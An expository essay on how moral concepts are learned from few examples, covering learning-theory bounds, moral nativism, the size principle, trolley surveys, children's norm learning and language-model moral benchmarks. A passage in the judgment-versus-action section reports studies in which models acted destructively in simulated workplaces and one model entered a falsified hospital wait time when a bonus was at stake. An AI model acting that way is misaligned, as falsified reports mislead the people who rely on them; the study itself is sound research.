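# Which moral concepts can be learned from few examples, and which resist it

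## What it means to learn a moral concept from few examples

A moral concept is a distinction between acts or situations, such as fair and unfair, that bears on what ought to be done. Children, adults and language models all apply such distinctions to new cases. Few-shot learning means learning to apply a distinction from a handful of labelled examples. Some moral distinctions seem easy to learn this way, while others, including fairness and harm, may need many examples. Researchers' competing explanations are that part of moral thought is inborn, that ordinary statistical inference is enough to learn simple rules, that the examples only point to a concept the learner already has, and that moral concepts have no simple boundary to learn.

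A learner might see three acts labelled "wrong". A man takes a wallet from a stranger's coat, a woman walks out of a shop with a jacket she hasn't paid for, and a boy rides off on somebody's bicycle and keeps it. The learner must then judge three new cases. One person borrows a neighbour's ladder without asking, another pockets the extra change a cashier hands over by mistake, and a third watches a theft and does nothing.

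The three thefts have at least three features in common. The owner never handed the thing over, somebody means to keep it for good, and the person being judged ends up with it. A rule about wrongness could require any combination of these features, including none, which makes eight possible rules. Under all eight, the three thefts are wrong. But each new case lacks a different feature. The borrower doesn't mean to keep the ladder, the cashier handed the customer the money, and the bystander gained nothing. Each rule therefore gives a different set of verdicts on these three people, and the thefts leave every set open, from "all three did wrong" to "none did".

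The eight rules are the learner's hypothesis space, the set of rules or boundaries it can consider. The learner faces underdetermination, meaning that several hypotheses fit all the examples seen. Inferring people's values from their behaviour has the same problem. In an example from *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025), Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can.

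More thefts of the same sort would not help the learner choose between hypotheses that fit them equally well. For that it needs an inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one such hypothesis over another. The textbook page *7.6 Limitations* (artint.info) explains that a learner without a bias can only memorise, because its examples fix the answers only for cases it has seen. The most common bias is a preference for the simplest rule, though which rule is simplest depends on the language the learner uses to express its rules. Another is the size principle, which favours the narrowest hypothesis that covers the examples, and does so more strongly with each new one.

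The wallet, the jacket and the bicycle are clear cases, which competent judges classify alike and without hesitation. The ladder is a boundary case, where a small change of fact changes the verdict. Most people will let it pass if the neighbours have lent each other tools for years, but not if the owner refused yesterday. Datasets of moral scenarios often make a similar division. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) uses and describes MoralChoice, which has 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, such as helping or ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run, and 680 high-ambiguity ones, such as respecting or refusing a relative's wish for assisted suicide. The assisted-suicide case differs somewhat from a boundary case. It is hard because either choice breaks some moral rule, so a learner could understand each rule perfectly and still not know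 what to do.

### How many examples a blank learner needs

Learning theory puts a number on the problem. Suppose the learner picks any rule in its space that fits all its examples. In their textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014), Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David prove that the rule will probably be approximately correct if the number of examples, m, satisfies

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

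Here |H| is the number of hypotheses in the space, and ln is the natural logarithm. ε is the error rate the learner will accept on new cases, and δ is the accepted risk that an unrepresentative sample will lead the learner to a rule whose error rate exceeds ε.

In the proof, a rule is bad if it errs on more than a share ε of cases. A bad rule gets one random case right with probability at most 1 − ε, and m independent cases right with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that at least one of them fits all m examples is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this bound to be at most δ and solving for m gives the formula.

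With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a learner with 8 hypotheses needs about 51 examples and a learner with 1,000 needs about 100. Doubling the number of hypotheses adds only about seven examples, but lowering the allowed error rate ε to 0.01 raises the number needed for 8 hypotheses to 508. The formula gives no guarantee for a sample as small as the three thefts.

The bound rests on two assumptions, and moral learning strains both. One is that the true rule is somewhere in the space. Show the learner a fourth person, who buys a jacket, with the label "not wrong". In terms of the three features, buying the jacket and pocketing the extra change are the same act: the owner handed something over, and the person who received it has it and means to keep it. So the learner must now acquit the customer as well. Someone who thinks that pocketing the change is wrong relies on a fact, the cashier's mistake,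 that appears in none of the eight rules, and no number of examples will put it there. When the true rule lies outside the space, the most a learner can hope for is to come within ε of the best rule inside it. This weaker goal also costs more. In the general result that MIT's *Learnability and VC Dimension* sets out, the number of examples grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, which at ε = 0.1 is a factor of ten. (The same course notes cover infinite spaces, such as every possible threshold for "too much harm". There the size of the space gives way to its VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the rules in it can label in every possible way.)

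The other assumption is that training and test cases are drawn independently and at random from the same source. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a learner that trains on cases about wallets and bicycles and then faces cases about ladders and bystanders. Even where the assumption holds, ε is an average over all cases. If one case in ten is a boundary case, a learner can misjudge every boundary case and still satisfy ε = 0.1. A low error rate on a test made mostly of clear cases is therefore weak evidence that the learner has found the concept's boundary.

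Real learners can also do much better than the bound, because it covers the worst case, allowing for any true rule in the space, any source of examples, and a learner with no preference among the rules that fit. The formula still gives 30 examples for a learner considering only one hypothesis, who needs none if that hypothesis is right. Labels for the borrower, the customer and the bystander would identify the true rule among the eight with three examples instead of 51, since each label rules out half of the remaining rules. A strong bias towards the right sort of rule also reduces the number of examples needed, but an equally strong bias towards the wrong sort leaves the learner confidently mistaken, and a few examples may not be enough to correct it.

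### What a pretrained model brings to the examples

Before a language model is given examples of a moral concept, it has already learned from predicting large amounts of text. This first and longest stage of training, called pretraining, sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. There are then two ways to give it examples. In-context learning puts them in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, while fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights. *MoralReason* (2025) describes fine-tuning models on 680 highly ambiguous scenarios, with reasoning written out for different ethical theories. The tuned models applied utilitarian reasoning (which weighs overall welfare) and deontological reasoning (which weighs duties) to scenarios they had not seen.

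A model given three examples of theft in a prompt has seen "few examples" only if we ignore pretraining, when it processed a great many sentences about stealing, borrowing and honesty, often with somebody's verdict attached. There is evidence that models learn moral distinctions this way before they see any labelled example. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that pretrained models already separate moral categories much as human labels do. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) describes probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, for six categories including care versus harm and fairness versus cheating. The six corresponding directions in that activity were related but distinct, so the models had more than a single general detector for moral content. Probes show that this information is present in the model,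 but not that the model uses it to reach a verdict.

Prior training also limits what the prompt can do. According to *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025), in-context learning works only if the new task is at least somewhat related to the pretraining tasks. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of failure. A model can misidentify the task from the context, or it can do badly on tasks that pretraining did not include. The first could easily happen with the thefts, because "illegal" fits the labels as well as "wrong" does, and the two differ in many other cases.

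Which reading a model chooses depends on its inductive bias. To measure this bias, researchers gave early GPT-3 models prompts in which two features predicted the labels equally well (*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, 2023). The models had clear preferences. For instance, they strongly preferred sentiment to punctuation, and neither instructions nor more meaningful label words could reliably override a strong preference. A bias towards sentiment helps with sorting film reviews, but it is less reliable for moral concepts because people can describe a theft cheerfully and a harmless act with disgust.

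De Font-Reaulx gives an argument for why prior knowledge should help a learner so much. He has never had occasion to show that he doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, yet anyone can infer it, because a scorpion threatens his health and he values his health. When one value serves another, we can predict the first from the second, even for events without precedent. The argument is persuasive for the scorpion but less so for the ladder, where everyone may agree about what the owner values and still disagree about whether the borrower wronged him.

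Whether a concept can be learned from few examples therefore depends on the concept, the learner's hypothesis space and biases, and the accepted error rate. Three examples may be plenty for a pretrained model that is allowed to err once in ten cases, but useless to a learner with no prior knowledge at the same error rate. Children also have prior knowledge to draw on, since a three-year-old who hears that snatching is wrong already knows a good deal about what people own and want.

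### What tests of moral learning measure

An error rate also depends on what is being tested. Tests in this field measure three things that are easy to confuse: whether a learner predicts people's verdicts, whether it keeps the same verdict when irrelevant details change, and whether it acts on the verdict.

Language models are good at predicting moral verdicts. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had three people judge each of 500 items afresh from ETHICS, a dataset of short, labelled moral scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority on 88 to 89% of items, about as often as the human judges agreed among themselves. The three models scored between 82 and 88% on items about justice, compared with 91 to 94% on commonsense wrongs. Models and people agreed much less on the reasons for a verdict. When both picked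 the moral principles behind a commonsense verdict, their choices overlapped by 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the human judges' choices overlapped with each other by only 0.42.

A learner can also predict well with the wrong rule. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) tested four open models on 48 artificial, non-moral concepts, such as "at least two of these three attributes have the right level". The models saw 100 or 200 examples, enough to single out one concept, so ambiguity in the examples could not explain any failure. The models often labelled new cases accurately, but when asked to state the rule, they tended to add irrelevant attributes and allow too many levels.

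Whether a model's moral verdicts stay the same when a story is reworded is a separate question. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested this with 2,939 quarrels from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they were in the wrong, each rewritten in several ways. Small edits, such as a change of weather, altered the verdicts of four models 7.5% of the time, about as often as asking the same question twice. Retelling the story from another point of view altered them 24.3% of the time, and the changes were concentrated in morally ambiguous cases. How much of this counts as error depends on what one considers irrelevant, which is partly a moral question. For example, a third-person retelling keeps the facts but may lose the tone from which a reader judges whether the narrator is being honest.

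That defence does not apply to the distractors that Shaw and colleagues used, which were short, unrelated anecdotes placed before the scenario, such as one about a foul smell. Most of the models they tested wavered more in ambiguous scenarios than in clear ones. But even in scenarios with an obvious answer, unpleasant anecdotes made one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, about 30 percentage points less likely on average to choose the decent option.

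A child can consistently give the right verdict and still not act on it. Smith, Blake and Harris (2013), in *I Should but I Won't*, gave children aged 3 to 8 four scented stickers to share with another child if they chose. Children of all ages said they should share equally, but only the 7- and 8-year-olds did. The younger children knew the norm but gave it little weight when following it meant giving up stickers. Lack of willpower doesn't seem to be the reason, since in a second experiment the younger children correctly predicted that they would favour themselves. Children would therefore count as having learned equal sharing by age 3 if tested on their verdicts, but not until about 7 if tested on their conduct.

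Language models show a similar gap between moral judgment and action. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models with good scores on moral-judgment benchmarks have acted destructively in simulated workplaces. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured the gap scenario by scenario. In one, Dana must report a hospital's average emergency wait. The true figure is 38 minutes, but a bonus that pays for three jobs, including hers, depends on a figure below 30. As an observer, the model OLMo-3-7B consistently said that Dana should report the true figure. In Dana's place, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs. Across the scenarios that passed the study's screen, it took the action it had judged wrong 19% of the time, compared with 10% when nothing was at stake. The screen favoured scenarios where the model acted inconsistently, so the 19% is not an estimate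 of the general rate. The model also reasoned before judging but had to act at once. Meta and the research institute Ai2 each gave the same pretrained Llama-3.1 weights their own further training. Meta's version had the gap and Ai2's had none that the test could detect, so pretraining alone does not determine whether a model acts on its moral judgments.

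## The view that moral structure is inborn

Moral nativists believe that some of a child's prior knowledge is present from birth. They model this view on Noam Chomsky's theory of language. Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008), in *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy*, illustrate the theory with a rule of English that few speakers could state. "Frank is foolish" can become "Frank's foolish", but "Frank is more foolish than Joe is" can't become "Frank is more foolish than Joe's". Nobody teaches children this exception, yet young children never get it wrong. Linguists in Chomsky's tradition conclude that children are born with principles that rule out most conceivable grammars, so children need only a small, messy sample of speech to choose among the rest.

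The philosopher John Rawls suggested in 1971 that our sense of justice might resemble our sense of grammar, and Gilbert Harman, Susan Dwyer and John Mikhail later developed the comparison. In *Mind Your Morals*, Dwyer (2008) complains that philosophers and psychologists have spent little effort on what makes moral life possible. Dwyer, Huebner and Hauser (2010), in *The Linguistic Analogy*, expect to find a small set of implicit rules behind everyday moral judgments. If such rules are inborn, a child who hears about the stolen wallet, jacket and bicycle never considers most of the rules that would fit those examples.

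"Inborn" can mean several things, which differ in how many examples a child would need. The philosopher Jesse Prinz, a critic of nativism, illustrates the differences with animals in *Is Morality Innate?* (2007). Much insect behaviour follows a fixed program and needs no examples. The blue-headed wrasse, a fish, has two settings, and the largest female in a harem turns into a male when the male that leads it dies. A starling inherits a capacity to learn songs, including those of many other birds, but it has to hear each song first. Hauser, Young and Cushman's proposal is closest to the wrasse, with universal principles and a limited number of settings that each culture fixes. A moral faculty that worked like the starling's song learning could be just as inborn and still need a great many examples.

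### The argument from the poverty of the stimulus

The main argument for nativism is that children apply some moral rule by a certain age, but have not yet met enough evidence for general-purpose learning to pick it out from the many other rules that fit. If so, something specific to morality must already have narrowed the set of rules they consider. Prinz, who states the argument in this form, thinks it would be powerful if nativists could find such a rule.

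Dwyer's candidate for inborn moral structure is the distinction between moral and conventional wrongs. Children begin to show it between the ages of 2 and 3, even though parents punish both kinds of wrong and don't explain the difference. Children all over the world also seem to end up with the same distinction, although parenting varies a great deal.

Research by Elliot Turiel, Judith Smetana and others supports the first premise. They compare people's judgments of moral breaches, such as kicking a stranger, with judgments of conventional ones, such as wearing pyjamas to the office. People treat the kick as more serious, explain that it is wrong because it hurts someone, and say it would still be wrong if the authorities allowed it. Reviews by Smetana and Turiel in the 1990s found this pattern across cultures, religions, economic classes and age groups. The answer about authority matters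 most for Dwyer's argument, because a child who gives it must have learned more than a list of what adults forbid.

Later critics, including Daniel Kelly and Stephen Stich, pointed out that the three signs of a moral wrong often occur separately. Prinz gives several examples. Taking the last cookie without offering to share it is a minor moral wrong, while going to work naked is a serious breach of convention. Some people think it morally wrong to clean a toilet with the national flag, although this hurts nobody. Some Jews say that mixing meat and dairy is wrong only because God forbade it, and only for Jews. Prinz concludes that a single rule usually has both moral and conventional parts. Wearing shoes inside a Japanese home, for instance, breaks a local custom and shows disrespect. A three-year-old who gives the expected answers may therefore have learned three separate regularities about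 wrongdoing rather than the single distinction that Dwyer's first premise needs.

Prinz also rejects the second premise. In the studies he cites, parents respond to moral breaches by asserting their power and talking about rights, and to conventional ones by reasoning and appealing to social order. Evidence from Japan and India is similar. At a party with four toddlers aged about 18 months, he noticed that parents met aggression with anger, time in the corner and a demand for an apology, but never got angry about bad manners. Other children also teach the difference, since they may laugh at a classmate in pyjamas but will turn on one who starts fights.

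A weakness of this evidence is that the studies observed parents of three-year-olds, and according to Dwyer, children already draw the distinction by that age. For younger children, Prinz has only the party and a presumption that parents behave the same way earlier. Scolding also labels only the acts that children commit, so it doesn't teach them about acts such as embezzlement. Prinz answers that adults tell children not to harm others, a rule that covers new cases. He predicts that children will be bad at guessing what adults think where there is no such rule, as with sexual morals or deference to rank. He challenges nativists to name one moral inference that children make without enough instruction.

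Sterelny, in *Moral nativism*, gives a different reason for thinking the input is rich. He accepts that children acquire norms reliably and that their ability to do so is probably an adaptation, but he attributes much of the reliability to adults, who organise the next generation's learning environment. An adult who makes two children take turns on a swing, for example, is choosing their training cases. As in the theft example, a few well-chosen cases can replace many random ones, so the small number of examples a child meets may be a poor measure of how much adults teach.

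### Mikhail's analysis of an act

In *The Poverty of the Moral Stimulus*, Mikhail (2008) replies that critics have made the task look too easy. He disagrees with the philosopher Chandra Sripada and argues that moral learning is not a matter of acquiring simple commands such as "share your toys", because the judgments of adults, and even of young children, are considerably more complex. If he is right, Prinz's formula about not harming others would leave much of what children know unexplained.

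The best-known illustration is a pair of trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version of the bystander case, a passenger called Denise can turn the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, Frank can stop it only by pushing a heavy man off a bridge into its path. Most people would allow Denise to act but not Frank. Counting lives can't explain the difference, because both would sacrifice one person to save five. Nor can a plain rule against killing, which would forbid both actions.

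Mikhail (2007), in *Universal moral grammar*, explains the difference by treating people as intuitive lawyers with tacit knowledge of two legal rules, the prohibition of intentional battery and the principle of double effect. Before applying these rules, a person has to work out the structure of the act, starting with the causal order of its events. When Denise turns the trolley, it leaves the main track and the five survive. Her act also starts a second branch of events, in which the trolley runs down the side track and kills someone. Frank's act starts a single chain of events in which he pushes the man, the trolley hits him and stops, and the five survive.

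Next, the listener marks the deaths as bad effects and the rescue as a good one, then infers what Denise and Frank are trying to do. The stories leave this out, so the listener assumes that they aim at the rescue. An effect is a means if it lies on the causal path to that aim, and a side effect if it branches off. We can check this by imagining the one victim gone. Denise's plan would still work but Frank's would fail, so only Frank needs the trolley to hit somebody.

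One rule prohibits battery, which is roughly harmful contact with a person who hasn't consented. Denise and Frank would both knowingly cause it, so under this rule alone both would be acting wrongly. The other rule, the principle of double effect, allows an exception when the harm is only a side effect, the good outweighs it and there is no better option. Denise meets these conditions, but Frank doesn't, because battery is his means of saving the five.

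Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) point out in *Presumed Innocent?* that many theories of moral judgment ignore how people infer someone's aims, or assume an answer without evidence. The paper connects this inference with the legal presumption of innocence.

Mikhail's analysis would help a child judge new cases because it applies to acts of any kind. Hauser, Young and Cushman describe moral principles as containing placeholders for an agent, an intention, an action, a recipient and a consequence. In their example, a mother who hits her three-year-old for no reason and a three-year-old who hits his mother fill these placeholders differently, and we judge the two acts differently. A child born with the placeholders would have many of the right features in its hypothesis space from the start. The learner in the theft example lacked one such feature, the cashier's mistake.

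### What the trolley surveys found

The largest early test of these judgments ran on a public website from September 2003 to January 2004. Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, collected answers from about 5,000 visitors in 120 countries. The Denise and Frank cases differ in more than the victim's role, because Frank also touches the man and creates a new threat to him. The researchers therefore wrote a more closely matched pair, Ned and Oscar. Each can throw a switch that temporarily diverts the trolley. Ned would send it into a man heavy enough to slow it down. Oscar would send it into a heavy object that happens to have a man standing in front of it. The percentages come from the first dilemma each visitor judged.

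| Case | Possible action | Harm to the one person | Judged permissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denise | Turn the trolley onto a side track | Side effect | 89% |
| Frank | Push a man off a footbridge | Means | 11% |
| Ned | Divert the trolley into a heavy man | Means | 56% |
| Oscar | Divert the trolley into an object behind a man | Side effect | 72% |

The difference between people's verdicts on Denise and Frank appeared in all 36 demographic groups large enough to test, and the difference for Ned and Oscar in all 16. Few people could explain their own verdicts. Of the 330 who allowed Denise's act but not Frank's, and whose explanations the researchers could score, 30% based the verdict on any factual difference between the cases. Among those who had read moral philosophy, only 41% did. For Ned and Oscar, 3 of 23 people did so. These results support the second premise of the nativist argument,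 since parents who can't state a principle can't teach it by stating it. They could still pass it on through their reactions to particular acts.

The results are weaker evidence for double effect itself. Approval was 16 percentage points lower for Ned, who uses the man as a means, than for Oscar, who does not. The gap between Denise and Frank was 78 points, so most of it must come from something else, such as physical contact or the new threat. A majority also allowed Ned to act, which the principle, as Mikhail applies it, forbids. When people judged both Ned and Oscar in one session, only 5.8% gave different verdicts, perhaps because the similar wording encouraged consistency. Cushman (2014), a co-author of the survey, later described the effect as tiny even by the forgiving standards of social psychology.

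Emotion could explain some of the difference between Denise and Frank. Joshua Greene and colleagues argued from brain scans that people react more emotionally to "personal" harms, such as pushing someone, than to impersonal ones, such as throwing a switch. In *Any Animal Whatever*, Mikhail classified 22 of the 25 personal scenarios from their 2001 study as battery or homicide and two more as rape or sexual battery. Strong reactions to these stories may therefore be reactions to crimes, and the scenarios can't show whether the emotion or the legal category came first. Comparing Ned and Oscar avoids this problem because both only throw a switch.

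The survey is little help in judging whether the pattern is universal, since 84% of the answers about Denise and Frank came from the United States. Even wider agreement wouldn't prove the pattern is inborn. As Prinz points out, most cultures have fire, clothing and weapons, which people invented because they faced similar problems with similar minds.

### What children should know early

If battery, intent and double effect are part of an inborn grammar, children should apply them early and with little teaching, but should need to be taught rules specific to one culture. Hauser, Young and Cushman also ask whether moral norms are like languages, in that children easily pick up those of their own culture while adults who move abroad have to memorise the new ones. They pose this as a research question and offer no data on it.

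The evidence on intent is mixed. Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg believed that young children judge acts by their outcomes alone and replace this concept with one based on intent between the ages of 6 and 10. According to Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013), later researchers have forcefully challenged this account. That removes one objection to nativism, but if the concept is inborn, nativists would still have to explain a shift towards intent during childhood. They can reply that children have the moral principle before they have the memory, or the understanding of other minds, to use it reliably. This may be true, but it makes their prediction harder to refute, because they can attribute any late success to these other abilities.

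Double effect would be a better answer to Prinz's challenge, since adults can rarely put it into words. Some studies have found that children also distinguish harm as a means from harm as a side effect. However, several experiments on this distinction also vary physical contact or personal force, which children could have learned to condemn from being scolded for hitting. A convincing test would need pairs of cases like Ned and Oscar. Even adults judge those two cases so similarly that a study of three-year-olds would have to be very large to detect a difference.

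Raising a child without any moral teaching would test this more directly, but it would be cruel. The nearest case is Victor, a boy of about twelve who came out of a French forest in 1799 after apparently growing up alone. His tutor, Jean-Marc-Gaspard Itard, once deliberately treated him unjustly. After Victor had worked well for two hours, Itard dragged him towards the closet where he had been locked up as a punishment. Victor had always accepted punishments he deserved, but this time he fought back and bit Itard's hand. Itard took this as proof that Victor had a feeling for justice. It doesn't show that the feeling was inborn, because Itard also wrote that Victor had little sense of justice on leaving the forest, and Itard had since spent a long time punishing him for stealing. Prinz adds that even rats can react violently when they are punished instead of getting a reward they expected.

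### Whether the inborn part is moral

Many nativists accept that cultures disagree about harm. They suggest that children are born with an incomplete rule, such as "don't harm anyone in group X, unless P", and learn from their culture who belongs to X and what counts as P. Prinz replies that the exceptions have no clear limit, since societies have allowed harm for punishment, conquest, initiation, beauty and fun. If he is right, the inborn part of the rule would help children with clear cases, such as an unprovoked attack on a friend, but they would have to learn the exceptions, where most boundary cases arise, from examples.

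The inborn part may not be specifically moral either. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argued that people have a specialised ability to detect cheats. People easily see how someone could break the rule "If you watch TV, your room has to be clean", but they do badly when asked to check a generalisation of the same form about salad and diet soda. Prinz objects that people do as well with a rule of prudence, such as one about unloading any guns kept in the house, as they do with the TV rule, which suggests a general ability to reason about rules. He gives a similar answer about psychopaths, who treated moral rules as conventions in James Blair's research. They have weak negative emotions of every kind, so their trouble with morality doesn't point to a damaged moral faculty.

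Cushman and Young (2011) make the same kind of argument about trolley problems. They argue that the distinction between means and side effects influences moral judgment through people's general ability to attribute intentions. Cushman later noted that most psychological theories treat double effect as an accidental by-product of how the mind works. On this account, a child with a general understanding of causes and goals would have the features Mikhail's analysis needs without a moral grammar to supply them. The child would still have to learn which combinations of these features people call wrong, and Shaun Nichols has argued that ordinary statistical inference is enough for that.

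## The view that ordinary statistical inference makes narrow rules easy

The philosopher Shaun Nichols agrees with nativists that children learn surprisingly subtle moral rules from little evidence, but he denies that they need a moral faculty to do so. In *Rational Rules* (2021), he argues that general-purpose statistical inference is enough. The book's main example is the act-based rule, which forbids causing an outcome but not allowing it to happen. Most people treat "don't steal" as such a rule. It forbids a girl to take a bicycle, but it doesn't require her to stop other thieves. A parent who scolds her for taking one has said nothing about other thieves, so the scolding also fits a wider rule that everyone should minimize theft. Nichols wants to explain why children still settle on the narrow rule.

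### The size principle

May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, explains the idea with a game. A friend on the phone picks one die at random from a set of dice with six to ten sides. She rolls it 12 times and gets a number below 6 each time. Any of the dice could produce these results, but a ten-sided die would probably have shown a 6 or higher at least once. The results are about 459 times as likely with a six-sided die as with a ten-sided one.

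For moral rules, let h be a possible rule, |h| the number of kinds of case it forbids, and n the number of examples. If someone draws the examples at random from the cases the rule forbids, then

P(examples | h) = (1/|h|)^n

as long as h forbids all of them. If it doesn't, the probability is zero. A narrow rule spreads its probability over fewer cases, so each case gets more.

Suppose that "don't steal" forbids 4 kinds of case if it is act-based, and 12 if it also forbids allowing theft. One example of stealing has a probability of 1/4 under the narrow rule and 1/12 under the wide one, which favours the narrow rule by 3 to 1. Three examples favour it by 3 × 3 × 3, or 27 to 1. The learner multiplies these odds by its prior odds, meaning how likely it thought one rule was relative to the other beforehand. Even if it began by thinking the wide rule ten times as likely, it now favours the narrow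 one by 2.7 to 1, a probability of about 73%, without having been told that allowing a theft is permissible.

The same reasoning works whenever one rule covers only some of the cases that another covers. As May explains, Nichols applies it to parochial rules, which bind only some groups of people, and to the distinction between intended and merely foreseen harm. A child might make a classmate cry to create a diversion, which is intended harm, or set off the fire alarm knowing the noise will make the classmate cry, which is merely foreseen harm. Intended harms are a subset of foreseen ones, so a child who sees adults condemn only intended harms should come to favour the narrower rule.

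How quickly this happens depends on how much the two rules differ in size. If they cover 12 and 13 kinds of case, three examples favour the narrower one by less than 1.3 to 1, and the learner needs 42 examples to reach 27 to 1. The size principle can therefore explain how people learn a large difference in scope from a few examples, such as the one between acts and allowings. It helps much less with a single disputed case, such as the borrowed ladder, where the learner would learn more from one label than from dozens of further thefts.

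### Acts and allowings

Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, offered the size principle as an alternative to emotion and an inborn moral grammar in explaining subtle moral distinctions. The blog post *Learning social rules* (2016) describes their experiments. People saw examples of someone breaking a rule by causing an outcome, then judged new cases. They extended the rule to other actions and outcomes, but applied it to failures to prevent an outcome only if the examples had included such a failure.

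Ayars and Nichols (2017) report in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* that a single example was enough to produce this pattern. The size principle can't easily explain such fast learning, since one example in the theft calculation favours the narrow rule by only 3 to 1. The participants probably expected an act-based rule from the start. A nativist could say that this expectation is inborn, but Ayars and Nichols suggest that it is an overhypothesis, a learned expectation about what kind of rules new ones will be.

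Someone who has opened several bags of marbles and found that each held only one colour will expect a new bag to be all blue after drawing one blue marble from it. Similarly, if nine out of ten rules a person has learned were act-based, they should favour an act-based reading of the next rule by 9 to 1 before seeing any example. One example then raises the odds to 27 to 1, which someone who started with even odds would need three examples to reach.

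In three studies, Ayars and Nichols tested whether people form such expectations. In one, participants learned either three act-based rules or three "consequence-based" rules, which also forbade allowing an outcome. Those who learned the consequence-based rules were more likely to think a new rule also forbade allowing an outcome. In another, three consequence-based rules had a stronger effect than one. In the last, participants read about either laws that punish only deliberate acts or laws that also punish accidents. Those who read about laws that also punish accidents were more likely to think a new rule covered accidents.

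These studies show that experience with a few rules can change what adults expect of the next one. They are weaker evidence about where the original expectation came from, because contrary examples could also weaken an inborn bias. A better test would use very young children, who have met few rules. They should need more examples than adults before they treat a new rule as act-based if the bias is learned, but may need no more if it is inborn.

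### Who a rule applies to

The most detailed test of the size principle concerns parochial rules. A common explanation is that people have a tribal bias and automatically assume that a group's habits bind only that group. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, asked whether ordinary inference could explain these rules instead.

They told 480 adults about an island of about 100 inhabitants from two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. A video then picked out four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, and labelled each one "against the rule". The rule might be wide, forbidding everyone to wear ribbons, or narrow, forbidding only members of that group. Under the wide rule, four random breaches would all come from that group only once in 625 times if it made up a fifth of the island. If it made up four-fifths,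 this would happen about 41% of the time, so the learner could infer little from it. The researchers also ran the 20% and 80% versions with 120 children aged 5 to 8. The table shows how often people applied the rule to a ribbon-wearer from the other group, and how often a learner who began with no preference between the two rules would do so.

| Size of the group shown breaking the rule | Learner with no prior preference | Adults | Children |
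|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the island | under 1% | 28% | 52% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | not tested |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 55% |

Adults were more willing to extend the rule when the group was larger, as the size principle predicts. But they extended it far more often than the formula predicts, and children extended it even more often. Partington and colleagues conclude that people are biased towards inclusive rules, the opposite of a tribal bias.

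No single bias of this kind fits the adults' answers, however. If we treat the percentages as probabilities, adults must have started out favouring the wide rule by about 240 to 1 in the 20% version, 10 to 1 in the 50% version and just over 2 to 1 in the 80% version. They may instead have given the four examples less weight than the formula does. A learner with no prior preference who counted all four together as six-tenths of one example would extend the rule 28%, 40% and 47% of the time, almost exactly as the adults did. Giving the examples less weight could be reasonable, since an experimenter picked them for one video and they are not independent draws. But this cannot fully explain the results, because such a learner would never extend a rule more than half the time, yet the children did, and so did about 70% of adults in a further version where the whole island belonged to one group.

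The effect of group size depended on the children's age. The researchers set aside about a fifth of the children's trials, in which the child didn't apply the rule even to another ribbon-wearer from the group in the video. In the rest, 7- and 8-year-olds applied the rule to everyone, including a visitor to the island, 24% of the time in the 20% version and 55% in the 80% version. For 5- and 6-year-olds, the figures were 62% and 58%, so group size barely affected their judgments, though it did affect how those who could state a rule described it. Younger children do reason from samples in other settings. In an earlier study by Kushnir and colleagues, 3- and 4-year-olds who saw someone pick blue flowers from a box of mostly red circles inferred that the person liked blue flowers. If children have the statistical ability by 4 but don't reliably use it to judge who a rule binds until about 7,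 something else must guide their early moral learning, and a default assumption that rules apply to everyone would fit these results.

Disagreement also helps people work out how widely a rule applies. In *Rational learners and metaethics*, Ayars and Nichols report experiments in which people used consensus about a moral claim to infer whether it was universally true. May recounts a comparison from Nichols's book, in which an Australian child learns that July is a winter month, then hears people in films call it a summer month. The child can conclude that each claim is true in the speaker's own hemisphere.

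A rule about ribbons has no moral content, and Partington and colleagues think learners may have different prior expectations about harmful acts. Earlier work suggests that children treat moral norms as binding on everyone and conventional norms as binding on their own group.

### A norm from a single action

Three-year-olds can infer a norm even when nobody has mentioned one. In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016) ran two experiments with 48 children each. In each of four tasks, a child saw an adult do something with no obvious purpose, such as pushing an object along with a piece of wood. The adult demonstrated the action to some children. Others saw a stranger at a nearby table do it, deliberately or by accident. A puppet then got much the same result in a different way, and the researchers noted whether the child objected.

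Children objected in an average of 1.56 of the four tasks after a demonstration, 1.13 after seeing the stranger act deliberately and 0.38 after an accident. In the second experiment, the adult pulled bark, crumpled paper and other junk out of a rubbish bag and laughed in surprise, which made it unlikely that there was a proper way to use the junk. Children objected less often but in the same pattern, averaging 0.94 tasks after a demonstration, 0.81 after a deliberate action and 0.19 after an accident.

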